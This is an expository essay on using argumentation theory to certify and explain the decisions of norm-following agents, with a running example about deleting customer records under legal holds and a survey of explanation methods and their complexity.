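An auditor can show that a rival outcome existed by producing one admissible set that supports it. In the tie, {B} is such a set, so the graph also supported keeping the invoices. To show that no rival existed, the auditor has to rule out every admissible set that contains an argument for keeping them. Deciding whether the graph has no such set is complete for *coNP*, the class of problems in which every "no" answer has a short witness. Here that witness is a rival set, but a "yes" answer may have no comparable witness.

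An auditor could also ask whether every preferred extension contains the argument for the decision. *Complexity in Finitary Argumentation* (2025) calls this *skeptical* acceptance, as opposed to *credulous* acceptance, which requires the argument to be in at least one extension. For preferred extensions, skeptical acceptance is complete for Π₂ᵖ, a class on the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, one level above NP and coNP.

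The extra level arises because an argument belongs to every preferred extension exactly when every admissible set can be enlarged to an admissible set that contains it. The checker would need a suitable enlargement for each starting set, and there may be very many starting sets. Twenty unrelated ties between pairs of policies produce 1,048,576 preferred extensions. Even in a small graph, one tree may not be enough. If an argument H, "the firm owes the customer a reply", has G as its only attacker, the proponent can answer G with either A or B. H belongs to both preferred extensions, but each of these trees shows that H belongs to one of them without covering the other.

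Many audits can avoid this work. A graph without cycles has only one preferred extension, and in any graph every preferred extension contains the grounded extension. A finite tree for A therefore proves that A belongs to every preferred extension. It also proves that no admissible set contains B or D, because such a set would be part of some preferred extension, which would then contain both A and an argument that attacks A. So the five-node tree for A rules out keeping the records, as long as the graph contains an attack between A and each argument for keeping them.

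The hard cases arise when the grounded extension doesn't settle the decision and the firm lets the agent act on a preferred extension instead. A firm that wants its decisions to be easy to audit has some reason to forbid this and have the agent refer ties to a person. The decision to refer a tie also has a short certificate. Let F be the function that takes a set of arguments and returns every argument the set defends. The grounded extension lies inside every set that F leaves unchanged. In the tie, F leaves {E} unchanged, and {E} contains neither A nor B, so the grounded extension contains neither. An auditor can therefore confirm that the graph didn't settle the decision by applying F once to {E}.

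Completeness results cover whole classes of graphs, including the hardest, so a particular graph may be easy. A graph with 31 arguments has about 2.1 billion sets of arguments, few enough for a computer to check them all. Dung and colleagues thought the procedures for skeptical reasoning available in 2005 were probably too inefficient for general use. Dvořák, Järvisalo and colleagues (2014) used SAT solvers, programs that determine whether a logical formula can be true, on such problems, and their approach outperformed existing systems in first experiments. But if the record contains only a solver's report that it found no rival, the auditor has to trust that solver or run another.

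### A tree of 4,093 nodes from 31 arguments

Trees repeat arguments, which is a practical drawback. Suppose an argument P0 has two attackers, and P1 attacks both. P1 also has two attackers, P2 attacks both of those, and the pattern continues to P10, which has no attackers. The graph contains 31 arguments (11 P-arguments and their 20 attackers) and 40 attacks.

In the tree for P0, the proponent has to answer each of the two attackers separately, so P1 appears twice. Each copy of P1 has two attackers, so P2 appears four times, and P10 appears 1,024 times. The tree has 2,047 proponent nodes and 2,046 opponent nodes, or 4,093 in total. If the pattern continues to P20, the graph has 61 arguments and the tree has 4,194,301 nodes.

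The defence set contains only the 11 P-arguments, and checking that it is admissible takes two passes through the 40 attacks. A company's policies are unlikely to contain ten layers of exceptions to exceptions. With three layers, the tree has 29 nodes for 10 arguments. A person could read that, but most of it would be repetition.

Dung and colleagues' algorithm for finding a defence avoids much of this repetition. It keeps one list of the assumptions the proponent has already relied on and another of those the proponent has already attacked, so it deals with each only once. It also lets the proponent attack an argument before the opponent has finished building it. If five arguments for keeping the records all assume that the records are invoices, one reply to that assumption answers all five. A stored audit record could also save space by giving the defence of each argument once and referring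 back to it.

Replacing the finite tree with its defence set loses the proof that P0 belongs to the grounded extension. The set's 11 arguments are admissible, but an admissible set can contain arguments outside the grounded extension. In the tie, for example, {A, E} is admissible even though the grounded extension does not contain A.

### Strongly admissible sets

Baroni and Giacomin introduced a stricter kind of set that closes this gap. *Strong admissibility revisited* (Caminada and Dunne, 2019) defines a set as *strongly admissible* if each member is defended by a strongly admissible subset that does not include that member. The definition is recursive, but each step leaves out at least one argument, so it eventually reaches the empty set, which is strongly admissible. No argument can therefore contribute to its own defence, even indirectly.

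Caminada and Dunne test a set by starting with nothing and adding, in each round, the members that are defended by those already added. The set is strongly admissible exactly when every member is eventually added. For {A, C, E} in the deletion graph, C and E are added in the first round and A in the second. For {A, E} in the tie, E is added and the process stops, because A must be defended against B and only A, which has not been added, attacks B.

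A set can fail this test even if all its members belong to the grounded extension. In the graph where A and B attack each other and C attacks B, the grounded extension is {A, C, E}. The set {A, E} is admissible and lies inside it, but within that set only A defends A against B. A record with only A and E would leave out C, the argument that breaks the tie between A and B.

The grounded extension is the largest strongly admissible set, so any strongly admissible set that contains an argument proves that the grounded extension contains it too. If the record also stores the round in which each argument enters, the certificate for the deletion fits in three rows:

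| Accepted argument | Round | Attackers | Replies from earlier rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1 | none | none needed |
| E | 1 | none | none needed |
| A | 2 | B, D | C against B, E against D |

The auditor checks that each row lists all the attackers in the stored graph, and that each reply attacks the argument it answers and comes from an earlier round. For the graph with 31 arguments, the table has 11 rows, from P10 in round 1 to P0 in round 11, and proves as much as the tree with 4,093 nodes. Tables for different arguments in the same graph can also share rows, since Caminada and Dunne show that two strongly admissible sets can always be combined into another strongly admissible set.

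They find the same contrast between two dialogue games for the grounded extension. As the number of arguments accepted or rejected by the underlying strongly admissible set increases, the number of moves can grow exponentially in one game but grows only linearly in the other.

One might want the record to contain the shortest possible certificate, here a smallest strongly admissible set that contains a given argument. *Minimal Strong Admissibility* (Caminada and Dunne, 2020) shows that finding such a set is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. Finding a set that is at most twice the smallest size, or any other fixed multiple of it, is also NP-hard.

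Choosing replies is difficult because each choice affects the whole set. Suppose the deletion graph also contains an argument X, "a court has ordered the deletion", which attacks both B and D. If X has no attackers, {A, X} is a certificate with two arguments instead of three. If X has attackers, defending it may take more arguments than it saves, unless some of those arguments are also useful elsewhere. A large graph can contain many such choices, each affecting the others.

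An audit does not need the smallest set. Once the software has computed the grounded extension, it can start from A, choose one reply from an earlier round for each attacker, and then repeat this for the attackers of each reply. This is quick and always produces a valid certificate, though it may be longer than necessary. The shortest certificate may not be the most useful. A reviewer who saw only {A, X} and then learned that the court order was a forgery might reverse the deletion, even though C and E would have justified it without the order. Explanations that pick out necessary or sufficient arguments address this problem more directly.

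### What the checker needs besides the certificate

Dung and Thang observe in *A Unified Framework for Representation and Development of Dialectical Proof Procedures* that the soundness of a dispute depends on the opponent's moves and its completeness on the proponent's. A procedure may fail to prove something true if it misses a possible reply, but missing an attack may lead it to "prove" something false. The checker should therefore take the list of attackers from the stored graph, not the certificate, because a tree for A that left out D would look complete to anyone who read only the tree.

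The checker should also reject any tree with an unanswered opponent node, because not all software that draws dispute trees uses the same definition. *Explainable Decision Making with Lean and Argumentative Explanations* (Fan and Toni, 2022) allows opponent nodes without a reply, so that a tree can also show why an option failed. Under that definition, a dispute tree does not by itself prove acceptance, and the checker has to test for admissibility separately.

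If the firm ranks its policies, the checker also has to recompute the defeats from the original attacks and the ranking. Otherwise, a mistake in applying the ranking would carry over into the certificate, and every reply in it would still appear correct.

With these inputs, a valid certificate shows that the decision follows from the graph, which settles the first of the auditor's four questions. This result depends on the list of attacks being complete. If nobody entered F, the argument about a second hold, the certificate for A passes every check even if there was a second hold.

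## Shorter explanations and explanations of rejection

A certificate contains what a checker needs, but most people who ask about a decision want a few sentences. The deletion graph has only five nodes, so there is little to cut. In a graph with 200 arguments, someone has to choose which to show, and that choice affects which mistakes a reader can notice.

### Arguments that bear on the decision

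An extension is a poor explanation because it can contain arguments irrelevant to the decision. If the deletion graph also contained the argument "the customer's billing complaint is closed", with no attacks to or from it, the grounded extension would include it alongside A, C and E.

*On Computing Explanations in Argumentation* (Fan and Toni, 2015) excludes such arguments by defining defence between single arguments. X *defends* Y if X is Y, if X attacks an attacker of Y, or if X defends some argument that defends Y. A set is *related admissible* if it is admissible and all its members defend one particular member, called the *topic*. An explanation of an argument is a related admissible set with that argument as its topic. In the deletion graph, A has exactly one explanation, {A, C, E}, which omits the billing argument because that argument defends only itself.

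Often there are several explanations. In Fan and Toni's example, an agent chooses a student residence in London over two hotels. One hotel is noisy, the other is fully booked, and neither is cheap. The price alone justifies the choice, and so do the noise and the full booking together. The deletion graph takes the same form if it includes X, the court order that attacks both B and D, and nothing attacks X. Fan and Toni's terms then apply as follows:

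- {A, X} is *minimal*, because no explanation has fewer arguments.
- {A, C, E} is not minimal but is *compact*, because no smaller part of it is an explanation.
- {A, C, E, X} is *verbose*, because no larger explanation contains it.

Software can also find an explanation by computing an extension and keeping only the members that directly or indirectly defend the argument in question. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes a pipeline for agents that have to follow norms. The paper takes this method from later work by AnneMarie Borg and Floris Bex and treats the result as a justification for accepting the argument.

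### Necessary and sufficient arguments

Borg and Bex (2020), in *Necessary and Sufficient Explanations in Abstract Argumentation*, call an argument *relevant* to A if it directly or indirectly attacks or defends A and does not attack itself. They then define two ways in which arguments can matter to the acceptance of A:

- A set is *sufficient* if its members are relevant to A, do not attack each other, and defend A against all its attackers, including indirect ones.
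- An argument is *necessary* if it is relevant to A and every admissible set that contains A also contains it.

In the deletion graph, C and E are each necessary and together sufficient, so an auditor with time to check only two claims should check those.

Once the court order is added, {X} and {C, E} are each sufficient, so no single argument is necessary. The deletion would stand even if the court order were a forgery.

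However, a decision can survive the removal of an argument that counts as "necessary" for it. Suppose the original graph also contains Z, "the records are invoices, but the seven years are over". Z attacks B, and C attacks Z because C denies that the records are invoices. No admissible set can contain Z, so C still counts as necessary for A. But if C turns out to be false and the auditor removes it, Z defeats B instead and the agent should still delete. To find out if a decision depends on an argument, the auditor has to remove the argument and recompute. *Strong Explanations in Abstract Argumentation* makes the related point that fewer arguments than an admissible set contains can be enough for acceptance.

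### Explaining a refusal

People are more likely to ask for reasons when they are refused. If the graph includes F, the argument about a second hold, and legal holds rank above the privacy policy, the grounded extension is {C, D, F}. The agent therefore keeps the records, and the customer wants to know why.

Borg and Bex's basic answer collects every argument that directly or indirectly attacks A and drops those that the extension attacks. B and D attack A directly, and F attacks it indirectly by attacking E, which defends A. C defeats B, which leaves {D, F}. D is the argument that a legal hold covers this customer, and F is the argument that the release covered only one of two holds. Čyras and colleagues note in their survey that explanations in the form of extensions keep the relationships between arguments implicit. The same is true of {D, F}, which omits E, the argument about a release,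 so a reader has to guess that F answers it.

Their definition of a sufficient explanation for rejection needs more care. Any set of relevant arguments qualifies if one of them attacks A directly, because accepting that attacker would be enough to rule out A. The attacker may already have been defeated, so {B} is sufficient even though C defeats B. Software that showed customers the smallest sufficient set could pick {B} and tell this customer that the firm must keep invoices for seven years, even though the records are chat transcripts. The software should choose only among attackers that the extension accepts.

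For rejection, Borg and Bex call an argument necessary if A would be accepted without it. By this definition, D and F are necessary and B is not. If C were also missing from the graph, B would be accepted and no single argument would be necessary, because the retention policy and the legal hold would each block deletion. A letter that mentioned only the hold would then mislead the customer, who might wait for the firm to release the hold and be refused again.

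### How much of the graph settles a rejection

A reader who saw only A and D would conclude that the agent should keep the records. Adding E would reverse that conclusion and adding F would restore it, so part of a graph can lead to the right answer by luck.

*Explaining Non-Acceptability in Abstract Argumentation* (Saribatur, Wallner and Woltran, 2020) rules this out with a stricter condition. A set of arguments *strongly rejects* A if no admissible set contains A in the graph restricted to those arguments, and this remains true whichever other arguments are added back. {D, F} strongly rejects A because nothing in the graph attacks F, so no admissible set can use E to defend A. Both D and F are needed, since removing either one alone from the full graph makes A accepted.

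They also prove that a strongly admissible set strongly rejects any argument it attacks. The certificate for accepting D, with F in round 1 and D in round 2, is therefore also a certificate for rejecting A. An auditor can check a rejection this way whenever the grounded extension attacks the rejected argument.

Rejections that involve a tie are harder to explain. In the earlier case, the privacy policy (A) and the retention policy (B) attack each other and both attack G, "close the request without a reply, because no policy governs it". B alone strongly rejects G, since B's only attacker is A, and A attacks G too. {A, E} also strongly rejects G, but it is larger, so a program that looks for the smallest explanation would return {B}. This is a valid reason for rejecting G, but a reader who sees only the retention policy may think it prevailed over the privacy policy, when the graph leaves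 that conflict unresolved.

Saribatur and colleagues tested a program on 211 rejected arguments from a solver competition, in graphs of 7 to 10,000 arguments. The smallest explanations it found had at most six elements, which suggests that rejections usually have short explanations. But its best configuration finished only 95 of the 211 cases within the 15-minute limit.

*Smallest Explanations and Diagnoses of Rejection in Abstract Argumentation* (Niskanen and Järvisalo, 2020) used a faster method on graphs from the same competition and solved over 80% of the cases within a 30-minute limit. Some of the smallest explanations had more than 4,000 elements. The sizes reported earlier therefore partly reflected which cases the first program could finish. All explanations with more than 50 elements came from one family of artificially constructed graphs, so a firm's policies probably would not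 produce one that large, though neither paper tested policy graphs.

Niskanen and Järvisalo also compute *diagnoses*, sets of arguments whose removal would make the rejected argument acceptable. Fan and Toni had already studied these sets, which they called explanations, in *On Explanations for Non-Acceptable Arguments* (2015). The refusal has two smallest diagnoses, {D} and {F}, so the customer can contest it by showing either that no hold covers the records or that the release covered both holds.

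A diagnosis can also consist of attacks. Removing the attack from D to A would make A acceptable, and that attack prevails only because the firm ranks holds above its privacy policy. A lawyer for the customer might well want to challenge the ranking, but an explanation that lists only arguments would leave it out.

### Why this outcome and not that one

People who ask "why P?" often mean "why P rather than Q?" *Contrastive Explanations for Argumentation-Based Conclusions* (Borg and Bex, 2021) calls P the *fact* and Q the *foil*. When the fact is an accepted argument, the contrastive explanation keeps only the arguments that help explain both why the fact is accepted and why the foil is rejected. If no argument does both, it gives the two explanations side by side. The fact and the foil must be incompatible, and one must directly or indirectly attack the other.

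| Graph | Question | Explains the fact | Explains the foil's rejection | Contrastive explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| without F | Why A rather than B? | C, E | C | C |
| without F | Why A rather than D? | C, E | E | E |
| with F | Why D rather than A? | F | D, F | F |

The last row would suit a customer who has heard that the firm released a hold and does not understand why it still keeps the records. The answer gives the one fact they are missing, that there was a second hold.

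If the person does not name a foil, Borg and Bex suggest using every direct attacker of the fact. For A in the graph without F, the foils are B and D, and the answer is {C, E}, the same as the ordinary explanation. The explanation is shorter only when we know which foil the person has in mind.

### Fraud reports at the Dutch National Police

The Dutch National Police and the Dutch Ministry of Justice partly funded Borg and Bex's 2020 paper. The police use argumentation in several applications. According to *Explaining Arguments at the Dutch National Police* (Borg and Bex, 2021), explanations of such systems should let users understand, trust and validate them, and let experts verify that they work as intended.

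One application handles reports of online trade fraud, such as fake web shops. Bex (2023) illustrates it with an invented report in which the complainant paid for a bicycle advertised on eBay that never arrived. The seller claimed to live far away but, according to Facebook, lives nearby. The system extracts from this free text that the complainant paid, the product was not delivered, and the location was false. It then applies rules with exceptions, based on Dutch criminal law and police policy, to infer whether this is presumably fraud. It also estimates what new information, if any, could still change the conclusion. The complainant receives a response.

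That check for missing information would also help in the deletion case. An agent with a rule about partial releases could notice that a second hold would reverse its decision and look for one before deleting anything.

The police do not publish the real system, so Borg and Bex illustrate contrastive explanations with an altered version that assesses web shops. A complaint normally leads to an investigation, and a suspicious web address then leads to the conclusion that the shop is fraudulent. A retracted complaint blocks the first step, unless the police already know the owner. Registration with the chamber of commerce blocks the second, unless the shop has recently lost it. If the police know the owner and the shop has recently lost its registration, the system still concludes that the shop is fraudulent. Someone who asks why the retraction did not prevent this conclusion is told only that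 the police know the owner.

*Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (2024) reports two survey experiments, with 717 and 1,005 participants, on explanations in a mock version of the fraud reporting tool. The first compared explanations of the procedure, of the rationale, and of both. The second tested instructions for obtaining the outcome the person wanted. Every kind of explanation increased trust, and in the first experiment explanations also made people more likely to follow the recommendation. ALGOPOL's *Research into Value-Sensitive and Transparent Algorithmization in the Police* (2021), an early account of the first study, emphasised specific reasons, but the later paper suggests that people may respond to the effort of explaining, whatever the explanation contains.

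That result is worrying for an audit because a badly chosen explanation might produce as much trust as a good one. The experiments could not show whether explanations help people notice errors because, according to *Trust in algorithmic recommendations* (2021), every participant received the same recommendation. Professionals may also respond differently from the public. In *‘Just like I thought’*, an experiment with a mock predictive policing system, explanations had no effect on Dutch police officers' trust. The officers followed recommendations that matched their own judgment.

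### Who picks the explanation

Suppose the firm deletes the records using the graph without F, although a second hold exists. A colleague in the legal department knows about that hold and reads a one-line summary: "The agent deleted these records because they were chat transcripts, not invoices." This is a valid contrastive explanation, with B as the foil, but the colleague has no reason to object because it doesn't mention legal holds. With D as the foil, the colleague would have read that the firm had released the hold and could have supplied the missing argument.

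A program that always prefers the smallest explanation will leave out objections that take more arguments to answer, even if nobody intends it to. A firm could also exploit the choice between valid explanations by giving the one least likely to draw a complaint. It would then have most reason to leave out the objection that came closest to succeeding.

One reply is that a summary is safe if the firm stores the full graph and fixes the selection rule in advance. The firm then cannot tailor an explanation to a particular complaint. An auditor can rerun the rule to confirm that it produces the customer's summary, and can check the graph to see what the summary omitted. For this to work, the rule has to determine every choice, including which foil to use and which of two equally small explanations to show.

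This reply is convincing about the auditor, but the rule can still be a bad one. If the rule selects the smallest explanation, the firm could add an argument such as "the compliance office approved the deletion" to every graph and have it attack all the objections. As long as nothing attacked that argument, it would be the whole explanation every time, and the summaries would no longer include the transcripts and the hold.

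A better rule would show every direct objection to the decision with at least one reply. For the deletion, it would show all five arguments, so the explanation would be no shorter. In a graph with 200 arguments and four direct objections, the explanation could fit on a page, although it would still omit objections to the replies. A firm could add those that came closest to succeeding, measured by how few arguments one would have to remove to overturn the decision. By that measure, the retention policy and the legal hold came equally close, since each fails only because of a single reply.

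Even with a good rule, the reply protects only people who can open the graph. Customers usually receive only the summary, and busy colleagues who see no reason to look further usually read only that.

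## Dialectical explanations of why one norm prevailed

*Dialectical* explanations show the objections to a conclusion along with the answers to them, so a colleague can correct an objection that a short summary might have left out. These explanations range from a full printout of every argument on both sides to a conversation in which the reader chooses which objection to raise.

### Every tree for and against a claim

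*Formalizing dialectical explanation support for argument-based reasoning in knowledge-based systems* (García, Chesñevar and colleagues, 2013) proposed printing the full dialectical explanation of an answer. *Defeasible logic programming* (García and Simari, 2014) restates the method for DeLP, a system that answers questions from a program of facts, strict rules and defeasible rules. A user asks about a claim, such as "delete the records", and DeLP answers yes, no, undecided, or unknown if the claim does not occur in the program.

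To find the answer, DeLP builds a *dialectical tree* for each argument that supports the claim or its opposite. That argument is at the root, and each argument's defeaters are directly below it. Working from the bottom up, DeLP marks an argument as defeated if at least one of its defeaters is undefeated, and as undefeated otherwise. The answer is yes if at least one tree for the claim has an undefeated root.

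A winning dispute tree, by contrast, contains only one reply to each objection. Suppose the deletion graph includes the court order to delete (X), which attacks both the retention policy argument (B) and the legal hold argument (D). A dispute tree for deletion needs five nodes and may use X against both B and D. The dialectical tree has seven because it also lists C (these are transcripts) under B and E (the firm has released the hold) under D, so the reader can see that the deletion does not depend on the court order.

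The explanation consists of three sets of trees: those that establish the claim, those that establish its opposite, and those with a defeated root, for either side. For the original five-node graph, the first set contains the tree for A, the argument for deletion. The second is empty, and the third contains small trees for B and D.

Those small trees only repeat branches of A's tree, but the third set can also contain arguments that appear nowhere else. Suppose a marketing guideline says to keep transcripts for training new staff, and the privacy policy outranks it. The guideline is too weak to defeat A, so it does not appear in A's tree. But because it supports keeping the records, it gets its own tree, in which A defeats it. The reader can see that the system considered the guideline and why it lost. DeLP also distinguishes a *proper* defeater, which is stronger than its target, from a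 *blocking* defeater, which is equally strong or not comparable, so a reader can tell which defeats rest on a ranking.

This makes ties easy to recognise. If the privacy and retention policies conflict and neither outranks the other, A and B block each other. DeLP allows only a proper defeater to counter a blocking one, so neither argument can counter the other's attack. Both trees therefore have defeated roots, and DeLP returns "undecided".

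A drawback of dialectical explanations is their length. In an example from García and Simari, Bob is deciding whether to go to the opera on his birthday. The show is a reason to go. He usually sees friends on his birthday, which is a reason to stay at home, but friends and a show together are a reason to go. However, one friend is bringing a baby, which is a reason not to go. The answer is that Bob does not go, and the explanation contains four trees. The argument about the baby has no defeaters, so its single-node tree would have been enough to prove the answer. The other three show what happened to the remaining reasons. García and Simari recommend these explanations to programmers looking for the cause of unexpected behaviour. Compliance staff investigating a suspicious decision have much the same task, but a customer probably would not read four trees.

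Even this explanation contains only the arguments that DeLP can construct. No argument may contradict the facts, so if the modeller enters "these records are not invoices" as a fact, DeLP cannot build B. The retention policy then disappears from every tree, and the reader cannot tell that it might have applied. The modeller has to enter the claim about the records as a defeasible rule to keep the policy visible.

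The marks also may not match the grounded extension, because DeLP requires all the arguments on one side of a branch to be consistent with each other. For example, B could be met with a reply Z, "the records are invoices, but the seven years are over". C would normally defeat Z by contradicting the claim that the records are invoices. But B includes the same claim, and B and C would be on the same side of the branch. DeLP therefore excludes C there and marks Z undefeated, although the grounded extension rejects Z.

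### From a tree to questions and answers

A *discussion game* presents a tree one objection at a time. *Normative Practical Reasoning via Argumentation and Dialogue* (Shams, De Vos and colleagues, 2016) uses Socratic discussion, a game devised by Martin Caminada and colleagues. A defender begins with the argument in question. The questioner may attack any argument the defender has used so far, but may not repeat an argument. The defender must attack the questioner's latest argument. The questioner wins if both players use the same argument. Otherwise, the player who moves last wins.

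In the deletion example, the defender says that the agent should delete the records. The questioner brings up the retention policy, and the defender replies that the records are transcripts. The questioner goes back to the original claim and brings up the legal hold, and the defender replies that the firm has released it. The questioner has no objections left, so the defender wins.

If the questioner is a person, they decide which objections to hear about. This is an advantage over a summary, for which the firm chooses the foil. The colleague in the legal department who knew of a second hold could have asked about holds and spotted the mistake, but someone who did not know that a hold could matter would not have asked.

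Winning the game shows only that the argument belongs to some preferred extension. In the tie between A and B, the defender claims A, the questioner objects with B, and the defender answers with A again. The questioner may not repeat B, so the defender wins, but a defender of B would win the same way. A game for the grounded extension does not let the defender repeat an argument on the same branch, so neither A nor B can be defended. The transcripts of the two games can look similar, so the record should state which rules applied.

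Shams and colleagues apply the game to agents that choose between whole plans. Each goal a plan fails to achieve and each norm it violates attacks that plan. Conflicting goals and norms also attack each other, and the agent's preferences determine which attacks succeed. A plan is justified if some preferred extension contains it. Among justified plans, the agent prefers those that achieve more goals and then those that violate fewer norms, unless its preferences are complete enough to rank the plans directly.

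In one example, an employee has three goals: to go on strike, to submit a report and to obtain a certificate. Accepting company funding creates a duty to attend a meeting, and taking a theory test creates a duty to attend an interview, which conflicts with the meeting. One of the two best plans is to strike, obtain the certificate and miss the meeting. When asked why this plan leaves out the report, the defender answers that the plan includes the strike, which conflicts with the report. When asked why the plan violates the duty to attend the meeting, the defender answers that it fulfils the conflicting duty to attend the interview.

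Neither answer fully explains the choice. The agent prefers the interview norm to the meeting norm, but this preference doesn't appear in the dialogue. The agent has no preference between the strike and the report, and in the other best plan it submits the report instead of striking. A defender of that plan could reverse the answer and say that the plan leaves out the strike because it includes the report. The dialogue shows that the chosen plan is defensible, but not why the agent chose it over an equally good one. Shams and colleagues left it to future work to test how people respond to such explanations.

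### Why this obligation, despite that one?

A fuller answer would also show why the rival norm failed. *Towards Deontic Explanations Through Dialogue* (van Berkel and Straßer, 2024) requires this of any successful dialogue. (*Deontic* means concerning obligations and permissions.) The paper uses Input/Output logic, in which facts trigger norms, norms produce obligations, and constraints rule out incompatible obligations.

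In their notation, (φ, ψ) is the norm "given φ, it is obligatory that ψ". A raised f marks a fact, o an obligation, and c a constraint with which all obligations must be consistent. There are two kinds of argument:

- φᶠ, (φ, ψ) ⇒ ψᵒ gives a reason for an obligation. The fact φ and the norm together make ψ obligatory.
- φᶠ, (¬ψ)ᶜ ⇒ ¬(φ, ψ) gives a reason why a norm is inapplicable. The norm would require ψ, which the constraint rules out.

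An argument of the second kind defeats every argument that uses the norm in question.

Suppose a customer has asked for deletion (r), a legal hold is in force (h), and d stands for deleting the records. The privacy policy is the norm (r, d), and the hold policy is (h, ¬d). The system does not rank norms, so the hold has to get its priority from a constraint, (¬d)ᶜ, which requires obligations to be consistent with not deleting the records. The customer asks, "Why must you keep the records, despite your duty to delete them?"

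| Purpose | Argument |
|---|---|
| Reason to keep the records | hᶠ, (h, ¬d) ⇒ (¬d)ᵒ |
| Reason to delete them | rᶠ, (r, d) ⇒ dᵒ |
| The two are incompatible | rᶠ, hᶠ, (r, d), (h, ¬d) ⇒ |
| The privacy policy is inapplicable here | rᶠ, (¬d)ᶜ ⇒ ¬(r, d) |

Nothing follows the arrow in the third argument, which means that its premises are inconsistent. The explainer gives the first argument and asks the customer to support the rival duty. The customer gives the second and third, and the explainer replies with the fourth. Such a dialogue is successful if it meets four conditions:

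1. The explainer gives an argument for the claimed obligation and can answer all direct and indirect objections to it.
2. The dialogue contains an argument for the rival obligation that is incompatible with the explainer's argument.
3. The explainer defeats the argument for the rival obligation and can answer all objections to that defeat.
4. The arguments the explainer uses for the first and third conditions are compatible with each other.

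The example meets all four conditions. The customer could object that the privacy policy applies and therefore makes the hold policy inapplicable. The explainer's last argument defeats this objection too, because the objection relies on the privacy policy. Nothing can defeat the last argument, because it uses no norm. If the explainer can defend the claim but the customer cannot show that the two duties conflict, the dialogue is only *semi-successful*.

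Without the constraint, the two policies are tied. The explainer can then defend either duty in the game for preferred extensions but neither in the game for the grounded extension, so only a successful defence in the grounded game shows that one norm prevailed.

The grounded version is also convenient to audit. Van Berkel and Straßer prove that computing the grounded extension in their system takes at most two rounds. The first round accepts the arguments that use only facts and constraints, and the second accepts everything those arguments defend. Each objection to an accepted argument therefore has a reply that nothing can attack, so the auditor never has to follow a long chain of replies.

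But the auditor has to ask where the constraints came from, because in the example the constraint alone decides the outcome and no argument can challenge it. The constraint is also less selective than a ranking, since it disables every norm that would require deletion, including a court order that should outrank the hold.

Constraints have a more natural use when someone has already broken a rule. In the paper's worked example, Billie ought to help her neighbours. If she goes, she ought to tell them she is coming, and if she doesn't go, she ought not to tell them. Billie does not go, and when obligations are constrained to be consistent with this fact, she ought not to tell them she is coming. Similarly, an agent that had a duty to delete a customer's records and then confirm the deletion, but failed to delete them, must not confirm the deletion.

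The dialogue works less well for the original decision to delete. Once the firm has released the hold, "a hold is in force" is no longer among the facts, so if the customer's lawyer asks, "Why delete, despite the duty to preserve evidence?", they cannot construct an argument for that duty. The dialogue is only semi-successful, and it ends without mentioning the release, the claim an auditor would want to check.

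The rules also require the person receiving the explanation to supply the argument for the rival duty and show that the duties conflict. Few customers could do this without help from software. The open challenges Van Berkel and Straßer list include adapting explanations to what the other person knows, accounting for rankings of norms, and handling rival claims that turn out not to conflict.

### Explanations that survive new facts

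An explanation that answers every known objection can still fail when someone finds another fact. In *Stable Normative Explanations*, Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2022) call a set of facts *stable* for a conclusion if the conclusion still follows after adding any further facts consistent with the set. They also define a weaker kind of stability, which guarantees the conclusion only against additional obligations and permissions.

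Di Florio, Governatori and colleagues (2023) apply the idea to argument graphs in *Stable Normative Explanations: From Argumentation to Deontic Logic*. In their example, the law forbids credit activities without a licence and permits them with one. It also bans anyone who becomes insolvent from these activities, and the ban outranks the licence. Insolvency is therefore a stable explanation of why someone may not engage in credit activities, but a licence is not a stable explanation of why someone may, because the person could turn out to be insolvent.

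Stability is easy to misjudge by reading the rules. In a similar example in the 2022 paper, Governatori and colleagues describe the licence alone as stable for the permission, but this does not follow from the rules they print. Failure to pay a debt counts as insolvency, insolvency leads to a ban, and none of the printed priorities puts the licence above the ban, so adding an unpaid debt to the facts would remove the permission.

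In principle, a computer can check whether an explanation is stable, meaning that no set of additional facts would overturn its conclusion. This problem is coNP-complete, even though drawing the conclusions from any one set of facts takes only polynomial time. Governatori and colleagues infer that, without heuristics, it is not feasible in general for a program to question a user until it has enough facts to guarantee a legal conclusion. A firm's rules for one type of request may be much easier to check. If ten facts are still open, and each can be true, false or missing, a computer could check all 59,049 combinations one by one.

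Like the Dutch police's check for missing information, a stability test could alert an agent that a second hold would reverse its decision to delete. However, the definition of stability varies only the facts and keeps the rules fixed. If nobody wrote a rule about partial releases, a second hold would not change the computation. The missing rule that made the deletion wrong could then also let it pass as stable.

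However, the definition varies only the facts and keeps the rules fixed. If nobody wrote a rule about partial releases, a second hold would not change the computed result. The missing rule that made the deletion wrong could therefore also make it count as stable.

### A taxi in a hurricane

*Normative Narrator* (Neufeld and van Berkel, 2026) describes an agent that uses reinforcement learning to learn by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. A separate module, the narrator, restricts the agent's actions according to a set of norms and can explain the restriction.

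For each action available to the agent, the narrator lists the facts that would hold if the agent took it. It passes these facts, the norms and general knowledge about the environment to deolingo, a solver for logic programs with obligations and prohibitions. Deolingo determines which obligations and prohibitions would apply, and the narrator counts how many the action would violate. A filter then keeps only the actions with the fewest violations, and the agent must choose one of them. During training, the narrator can instead leave all actions available and penalize the agent for choosing one outside this set.

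If several actions tie for the fewest violations and each violates at least one norm, the narrator can compare the values behind the violated norms. For example, it can choose an action that violates a norm serving Duty over one that violates a norm serving Safety.

The explanation has two tiers, following Ralph Johnson's model of argument. The first, *illative* tier gives the reasons for each action: the facts, the norms that apply and the number of violations. The second, which the paper calls *dialective*, explains why the reasons for the alternatives were not enough. It contains a trace of the norms that applied, produced by the tool xclingo, and the comparison of values if there was one.

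Neufeld and van Berkel tested the system on a simulated taxi that picks up a passenger and takes them to a destination. They added rain that can turn into a hurricane. In an emergency, the taxi has to be at a safe place or, if it isn't there yet, head toward one. With a passenger on board, it has to be at the destination or, if it isn't there yet, head toward it. They trained the agent for two million steps, then measured its performance over 100 episodes and averaged the violations.

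| Measure | Without narrator | With narrator |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger delivered | 98% | 55% |
| Violations of "be at a safe place" | 10.01 | 7.98 |
| Violations of "head toward safety" | 6.97 | 0 |
| Violations of "be at the destination" | 2.66 | 6.24 |
| Violations of "head toward the destination" | 0.39 | 0 |

Total violations fell by 29%, from about 20 to about 14, while deliveries fell by almost half. Neufeld and van Berkel explain that the taxi sometimes waited so long at a safe place that the episode ended before it could collect or deliver the passenger. They don't explain why violations of the duty to be at the destination more than doubled. The norms include a permission that suspends this duty in emergencies, so waiting out a storm with a passenger on board probably isn't the cause.

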